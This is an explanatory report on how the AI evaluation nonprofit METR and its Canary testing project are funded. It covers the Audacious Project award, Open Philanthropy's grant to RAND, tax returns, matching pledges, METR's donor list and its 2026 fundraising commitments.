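The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set the goal that by 2027 any new AI system could undergo rigorous safety tests before its release. Canary's funding pays for METR and RAND to develop and run the tests, but gives them no power to make a company submit to them. METR works on whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, while RAND concentrates on misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

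With support from the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy, the Audacious Project connects donors with organisations that have ambitious plans. It chooses a new group of projects each year. Canary was one of ten in 2024, along with projects on school meals, methane emissions and the Great Barrier Reef. METR wrote that the initiative had "catalyzed" the money, which suggests that it organised other donors' giving rather than spending its own funds.

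The collective's published members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, but the list doesn't show who paid for Canary. It covers the whole collective, so a listed member might have funded school meals and given nothing to AI. It also ends with "and more", so Canary's donors may not be on it at all. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are not named, but because the list is incomplete, this is only weak evidence that they didn't fund Canary.

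Tax records are not much help in identifying the donors either. Grantable's *Ted Foundation Inc* counts $116.2 million in grants to TED's foundation from 48 funders between 2019 and 2024. The largest was the National Philanthropic Trust, with $35.3 million, and the third largest was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $12.5 million. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the records often name them instead of the original donors. The totals also include grants for all of TED's work. Canary's $38 million alone would be about a third of the six-year total, which suggests that many donors in the collective pay the projects directly.

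### Open Philanthropy's money for RAND

Open Philanthropy appears to have supported Canary separately. A secondary listing of its grants shows $10 million over three years to RAND for the project, dated September 2025. If the listing is right, the grant was nearly half the size of RAND's presumed share of the Audacious money. Open Philanthropy also named an evaluation project in the grant's purpose, which it had not done in either of its 2022 grants to ARC.

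This grant went to METR's partner and should not count towards METR's own funding. METR could still benefit, for example if RAND's researchers developed methods that both organisations used. But RAND has its own staff and part of the work, and there is no public sign that it passed any of the $10 million to METR. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic by September 2025, so his overlapping roles of 2022 did not recur.

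RAND's *Canary* credits The Audacious Project with the main commitment and does not mention Open Philanthropy. It lists RAND's discretionary research funds and "partner collaborations" as other sources of funding for related research, and the latter could include a grant like this one.

Open Philanthropy has also supported RAND's other work on AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a $6 million gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, which he assigned to the centre. The description does not mention Canary, so there is no good reason to add this gift to the $10 million.

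### METR's accounts for 2024

METR's tax return for 2024, its first year as a separate organisation, reported revenue of $13,639,155 and expenses of $8,234,524. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and ProPublica shows investment income of $36,120 as the only other source.

METR reported nothing under "program services", the line where a nonprofit normally records fees for its work. This is consistent with METR not charging AI companies, but it only partly confirms that METR takes no money from them, because METR would have recorded a company's donation under contributions.

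The public version of a charity's tax return generally omits donors' names, so researchers have to look for its donors in the returns of the organisations that gave. Impala found three such grants to METR in 2024, from ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest was ARC's startup transfer of about $4.5 million. The median was $184,000, so neither of the other two was larger than that. At least $8.6 million in contributions came from donors that Impala does not identify.

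The Audacious award probably accounts for much of the gap, but METR cannot have counted all $17 million in 2024. The full award and ARC's transfer would together have brought its revenue that year above $21 million. At least about $8 million of the award must therefore belong to later years, because the donors had attached conditions or had not yet made firm promises.

METR ended 2024 with a surplus of about $5.4 million, enough for roughly eight months at that year's rate of spending. Some of this may have been reserved for Canary, which would have limited how METR's managers could spend it.

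### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the team at ARC, continued to give to METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of the money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if METR also raises money elsewhere.

| Round | Direct grant | Matching pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $204,000 | None | $204,000 |
| 2025 | $120,000 | $428,000 | $548,000 |
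| 2026 | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | $2,201,000 |
| All three | $1,099,000 | $1,854,000 | $2,953,000 |

Even if METR collected all the matching funds, the three rounds would total less than the $3,247,000 that the evaluations team received in one round in early 2023. If it collected none, Tallinn's support would be about $1.1 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the terms of the 2025 pledge. Each organisation chose how much Tallinn would pay for every outside dollar, from 25 cents to four dollars. METR chose one dollar, so it needed $428,000 in outside donations by 30 September 2026 to claim the full pledge. The $120,000 in direct money was a "speculation grant", awarded before the round ended.

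Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund improved their chances by choosing a matching pledge, because the fund's algorithm gave credit for the outside money the pledge would attract. The fund said it wanted to make recipients more independent and encourage other donors to give. A matching pledge is a useful check on an evaluator's reliance on one person, though METR could satisfy it with a single other large donor.

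The 2026 round included a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both funders for dozens of organisations, including Apollo Research, which received $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz. For METR it lists only Tallinn, as it does for many others, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety. It gives no reason, and because so many organisations are listed this way, METR's entry is weak evidence of what Moskovitz thinks of METR.

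### METR's current supporters

METR's public list of donors gives no amounts. A foundation that gave $50,000 would look the same there as one that gave $5 million.

Foundations are the largest group on the list. Some, such as the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts, are long-established and mostly support causes other than AI. The list also includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded. As published, METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies does not cover former executives.

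The individual donors include Dylan Field, a co-founder of the design software company Figma; Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator; and several people from the trading firm Jane Street. Smaller donors can give through the donation website Every.org, which METR says combines their gifts and passes them on without restrictions.

METR also receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs donations to charities. The funds' managers choose the recipients, which protects METR from pressure by any one contributor but makes it harder for outsiders to see whose money METR is using.

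Two government bodies also contribute. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a supporter and also works with it as a partner. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable AI models, pays METR for technical assistance on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR describes this contract as a small part of its income. METR reported no income from services in 2024, so the payments probably began later, unless METR recorded them under another heading.

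The contract differs from a donation because the AI Office is buying specified help, which gives it some influence over what METR works on. But its interests are quite different from an AI company's, since a regulator has little to gain from a falsely reassuring test. A conflict could still arise if METR had to assess methods it had helped the AI Office design.

Neither METR nor Open Philanthropy appears to have publicly explained why METR's list of donors omits Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy might have declined to fund METR, METR might not have asked, or METR might have received a gift it has not listed. The omission does not favour any of these explanations. It also has no bearing on the 2022 grants, because those went to ARC and the list names METR's own donors.

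### The commitments of 2026

On 14 August 2026, METR reported that it had raised "commitments of around $71 million" in the previous six months. That is more than five times its revenue for all of 2024 and about four times its share of the Audacious award.

A commitment is a promise of money, which may take years to arrive because donors often pay in instalments. They may also attach conditions, as Tallinn does with matching pledges, or fail to pay if their fortunes change. METR could therefore have $71 million in commitments and still be unable to spend most of it this year. The difference between commitments and cash also affected the 2025 matching pledge, since the fund's rules required METR to have *received* the outside donations by the deadline.

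METR's accounts could show another figure, because under US accounting rules a nonprofit generally counts a firm promise as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the payments come later. It counts a conditional promise only once it has met the condition. METR might therefore report very high revenue for 2026 and a sharp fall in 2027, even if its cash income and spending changed much less.

If donors paid the $71 million evenly over three years, METR would receive nearly $24 million a year, almost three times what it spent in 2024. The actual schedule is not public, but METR can now afford to be much larger under almost any plausible schedule.

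Much of the money will probably go on staff. Salaries, excluding benefits and payroll taxes, made up about half of METR's spending in 2024. The highest-paid employee on its tax return, a member of the technical staff, earned $243,560. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams.

METR competes with AI companies for staff because its work requires people with recent technical experience. In the fundraising post *FYI*, Barnes explained that companies' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. An evaluator without recent technical experience might miss a weak step in such an argument. AI companies can also offer people with that experience shares that may become far more valuable, which a nonprofit cannot do.

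When pay at AI companies rises, METR has to offer new recruits more, and it probably has to pay its existing staff more too, or they may leave. A pay increase of $100,000 for each of the 25 technical staff, for example, would cost $2.5 million a year, about 30% of what METR spent in 2024, and METR would have to raise that money before it could add any researchers.

One commenter on Barnes's post praised METR's work but suggested that small donors in the effective altruism movement consider other organisations. The commenter took the Audacious award as evidence that METR could attract donors from outside the movement, and thought those donors would otherwise spend their money less well. METR's later fundraising strengthens that argument. A gift of a few thousand dollars now makes little difference to METR's budget, although many small gifts would still make it less dependent on a few large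 donors.
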